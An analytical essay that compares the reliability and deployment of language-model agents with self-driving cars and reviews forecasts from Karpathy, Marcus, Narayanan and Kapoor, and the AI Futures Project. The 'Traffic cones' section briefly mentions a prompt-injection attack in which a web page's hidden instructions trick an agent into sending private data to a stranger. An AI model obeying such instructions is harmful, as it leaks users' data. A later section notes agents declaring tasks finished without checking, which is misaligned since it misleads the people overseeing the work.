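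Karpathy wasn't sure how much language models could do without training for each task. He agreed that their intelligence is more general, and thought a system built only for driving might be harder to make because it can't draw on general training. But he said the models still had many gaps, and he didn't expect them to generalize perfectly "out of the box".

Scores since then favor Patel. The best models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-2's puzzles, each of which has a different rule.

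Evidence on the other side comes from a robot experiment at Tufts University, which Marcus describes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. Models that extend language models to see and to control a robot had to solve the Towers of Hanoi with blocks. With three blocks, the best of them succeeded 34% of the time, while a hybrid of a neural network and a conventional planning program succeeded 95% of the time. With four blocks, a version the hybrid had not seen before, it succeeded 78% of the time, and neither of the other models could complete the task.

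The puzzle suits a planning program unusually well because its rules fit in a few lines, so the hybrid might have much less of an advantage in a messy kitchen. Still, the experiment shows that adding one block can make a model with a lot of general training fail, even though a person who understood the three-block puzzle would see how to continue.

A new city can also be harder for self-driving cars than Patel's comparison suggests. Waymo had run driverless taxis in Phoenix for years before its cars began passing stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta.

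### Time to think

A self-driving car has to react within a fraction of a second, using a computer that fits in the car. Patel guessed that the car's model has only tens of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The leading language models are far larger, run in data centers, and can often spend minutes or hours on a task.

A language model's extra time is most useful when software can tell a good answer from a bad one. A small model completed the million-step Towers of Hanoi by voting among its answers, but extra thinking improved GPT-5 pro's results on work-related questions only slightly. An agent can also stop more safely than a car. An unfinished report can wait until morning, whereas Waymos that stopped during the San Francisco power cut blocked the streets.

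Karpathy thought Patel was roughly right, but he expected knowledge work to have its own limits on response time once very many people use the models, because someone has to supply the computing power. If a company has a model answer each question five times and uses the most common answer, the same chips can serve only a fifth as many customers. Some jobs, such as answering the phone, also leave little time to think.

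### Cheap copies

Waymo needs another car to carry more passengers at once. An AI company can start another copy of a model on chips it already has, and Patel pointed out that the company can spread the cost of training over all the copies. Karpathy agreed that this makes wide use much cheaper, saying "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

Many copies of a chatbot can also gather experience faster than a fleet of cars. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, but a chatbot used a million times a day reaches 275 million uses in nine months.

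Using a language model many times proves little about its reliability unless someone finds out which answers were wrong. A car company usually learns about a serious crash, but a customer may never notice a false sentence. If a person checks each answer for $5, proving that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 checks with no failures, which cost $150,000. Proving a rate below 1 in 100,000 in the same way costs $1.5 million. A large AI company could easily afford either test for one kind of work.

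Copies of a model share its faults as well as its skills. An accountant's bad habit affects only that accountant's clients, but a fault in a new model can reach every customer on the day the model is released. Robotaxis share faults in the same way, which is why Waymo has had to recall thousands of cars at a time. A correction can also reach every copy quickly.

### One task or thousands

Karpathy called driving "just one of thousands of things that people do". More can go wrong in software engineering alone than in driving, so he thought that making AI dependable for software engineering was in some ways a much harder problem.

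Each kind of work has its own long tail, and good results in one are weak evidence about another. OpenAI's agents, for example, are much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves finished models. At the same $5 per check, proving 99.99% reliability on 1,000 kinds of work would cost an AI company $150 million. Repeating the checks for a new version every two months would cost $900 million a year.

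But a model can do one of these tasks on its own before it has mastered the rest. An insurer could let a model handle changes of address and leave disputed claims to its staff, much as Waymo started in a few suburbs. The insurer's tasks are often easier to separate than the parts of a car trip, because a car that can't turn left safely is of little use on most routes, however well it does everything else.

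### Traffic cones and remote staff

Karpathy expects language models to run into social obstacles too, including questions of law and insurance. People have disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them, and he asked what the equivalent would be for AI in other jobs. One equivalent might be a web page with hidden instructions that trick an agent into sending private data to a stranger.

He also suspected that robotaxis depend on more human help than passengers realize. He said that "we haven't actually removed the person," only moved them out of sight, though he admitted that he didn't know how Waymo's system worked. Waymo's later account of its remote agents suggests that the company has removed most of the human work. Customers of "autonomous" AI services have a similar reason to ask how many people correct the output behind the scenes.

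### AI that speeds up AI research

Language models now help build their successors, which self-driving cars never did. Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026. His job is to build a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Hires OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy in Major Talent Win* (2026).

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

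Lifland and colleagues base this mainly on an estimate by METR, the group that measures time horizons. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7 (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8). That would put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario they published in April 2025.

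A 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress would require much more than a 1.7-fold increase in researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments.

The group used several methods to turn this speed-up into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
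| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that each point on a capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only results that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates agree partly because the methods use some of the same evidence. METR would not be surprised if the overall pace were from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI again accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4. A factor of 1.2 would be a much weaker reason to expect superhuman researchers in 2027.

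The group's own model had not predicted such a large effect. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons but reached no firm conclusion. Research may have accelerated that sharply, or METR's estimate may be too high.

### How the forecast has moved

*AI 2027* described AI taking over coding and AI research in 2027. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reported that the group behind it now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term refers to the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers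 than stop using AI for coding.

The group also changed its methods. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's time horizons were a weak guide because nobody knew how long a horizon an automated coder would need. They preferred to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers. Their forecast dates hardly changed then, but three months later they had moved even the more demanding milestone, the superhuman researcher, to 2027.

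Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a forecast that has moved this much in a year could easily move again. The group does check its past predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and they later raised this figure to about 75%.

The forecast will clearly have been wrong if, at the end of 2027, companies haven't deliberately slowed down and still need human researchers to match what a good human team could do. Evidence against it could come earlier if new estimates put AI's contribution back near 1.2, or if that contribution stops growing. The forecast would go untested if companies paused or slowed development, as Lifland and colleagues want them to do because they think nobody is ready to align such a system.

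### Can research outrun testing?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the Princeton reliability study, predict much slower change in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people and organizations to adopt it. AI could speed up the first stage much more than the other two. According to Prospect's summary, they expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, partly because of unusual situations like those that delayed self-driving cars. Safety is another reason, since systems that predict conditions such as sepsis in hospitals have often failed in real use.

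In slides on the same argument, Narayanan explains why slow adoption could hold back the technology itself. He says AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. That requires people to use it for real work, which they do only as they come to trust it. Self-driving cars had the same problem, since a company needed experience on the road to make its cars safer but couldn't responsibly release them everywhere to get it.

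The benefit of faster research depends on how much of the work is research. Suppose a further nine of reliability takes 20 months, with 12 months spent developing improvements and 8 months on trials in real use. If AI makes development 1.7 times as fast, development takes about 7 months and the whole process about 15. Even if development took no time, the trials would take 8 months.

In mathematics, a proof checker can test a result in a day, so nearly all of the work can speed up. Programmers can run many tests at once. A hospital may have to wait months to learn whether patients recovered, and running more copies of the model doesn't make them recover sooner. Simulations could replace some of this waiting, but someone has to show that they match the hospital's results.

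A superhuman AI researcher doesn't have to be reliable in the way a driverless car does, because an AI company can test 100 of its ideas and discard 95. The AI Futures Project could therefore be right about AI research in 2027 while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about hospitals. Their views are harder to reconcile if AI soon beats experts at almost all tasks, because such a system should also be better at designing safe trials and persuading people to adopt it.

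Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI will have sudden effects once it reaches some threshold of ability. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the effects may be gradual only at first, so a slow start doesn't prove that AI will behave like earlier technologies. Even so, Malcolm Murray, who worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, gave a reason to expect delay. He told The Guardian, which HotNews.ro cites, that the real world has enormous inertia and that AI would need many more practical skills to bring about something like *AI 2027*.

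According to Narayanan's slides, AI helped with only 0.5–3.5% of work hours, enough to raise labor productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points. The share has probably grown since, but that alone wouldn't refute him, because a person may still check everything the AI does. The evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor would be stronger if hospitals, courts and other cautious institutions handed whole jobs to AI within two or three years of a new model's release, with fewer serious errors than before. If this happened in many fields at once, their estimate of "decades" would look wrong.

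### Karpathy's change of mind

In October 2025 Karpathy said agents "just don't work" as employees because they couldn't use a computer well enough or remember what someone had told them. He estimated that fixing this would take about a decade, based on intuition from about 15 years in the field.

Karpathy changed his mind about the usefulness of AI agents within weeks. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he went from writing 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write 80% of it in December. He thought agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that an agent took 30 minutes to build a video analysis dashboard that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

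Karpathy remained careful about leaving agents unattended, and advised people to "watch them like a hawk" when the code mattered. The agents now made fewer simple syntax errors, but they still built on wrong assumptions without checking them or asking for clarification. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes him telling professional programmers who use agents, "You're still responsible for your software just as before."

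By October 2026 he was much more impressed. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports his view that the most advanced systems could do in weeks work that might take some of the industry's most experienced people years. He added that people couldn't keep up with the results. Mathematicians might need a long time to read 722 new manuscripts, and months after the Hugging Face incident, people were still working out what had happened.

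Karpathy has therefore changed his view of what agents can do much more than his view of how closely people need to watch them. His ten-year estimate would be clearly wrong if, by 2028 or so, companies could give ordinary office jobs to agents that learn on the job and need no more supervision than a new employee. His claim that every nine of reliability takes the same work would be weaker if failure rates were measured on the same tasks for several years and the later nines came much faster, without a matching increase in effort or computing power.

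### Where Marcus stands now

Marcus has also become more impressed by one product, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, which he wrote after the product's source code leaked on 31 March 2026, gives Claude Code that title but credits its success to the conventional software around the language model. He found a 3,167-line program at the center of that software, made up largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points. He therefore considered Claude Code "neurosymbolic", a combination of neural networks and explicit rules of the kind he had recommended for 25 years.

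Programmers call this surrounding software the harness. It carries out the model's requests, manages its permissions and controls what information it receives. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) cites an estimate that 98.4% of Claude Code's more than 500,000 lines surround a simple loop in which the model makes a request and the software carries it out. The article's author, who builds such systems for companies, says that rules outside the model have helped with known faults, such as declaring a task finished without checking it.

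The number of lines of code can't show how much of the improvement came from the harness, because a language model's abilities are in its parameters. Marcus is right that the software matters, as the ShellBench results showed. But Karpathy gave better models much of the credit for the change he saw in December. Running old and new models in both an old and a new harness could help separate the two effects. If new models did nearly as well in the old harness as in the new one, that would count against Marcus's explanation.

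In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus set a higher standard for general intelligence than high test scores. They ask for robustness, dependable generalization beyond well-known tests and resistance to systematic failure. Marcus thinks current systems fall short of this standard. Evidence against his view would be agents that do unfamiliar work for months, under varied conditions, and fail so rarely that the people using them stop checking their work.

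Most recently, Marcus (2026) wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* on 13 November that reliability might improve, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars invested. He admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected, but thought falling AI shares now showed that a bubble was bursting. Large, lasting profits from AI that works without close supervision would be evidence against this view.

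Karpathy was more optimistic about the investment when Patel asked him in 2025. He mentioned the telecommunications companies that overbuilt in the 1990s, but expected people to use the computing power that AI companies were building.

Falling share prices measure what investors expect, not how often models fail. Self-driving cars show that investors can lose confidence in a technology even when it isn't failing more often. Argo AI closed and General Motors gave up on Cruise, while Waymo, whose parent company kept funding it, went on to carry far more passengers.
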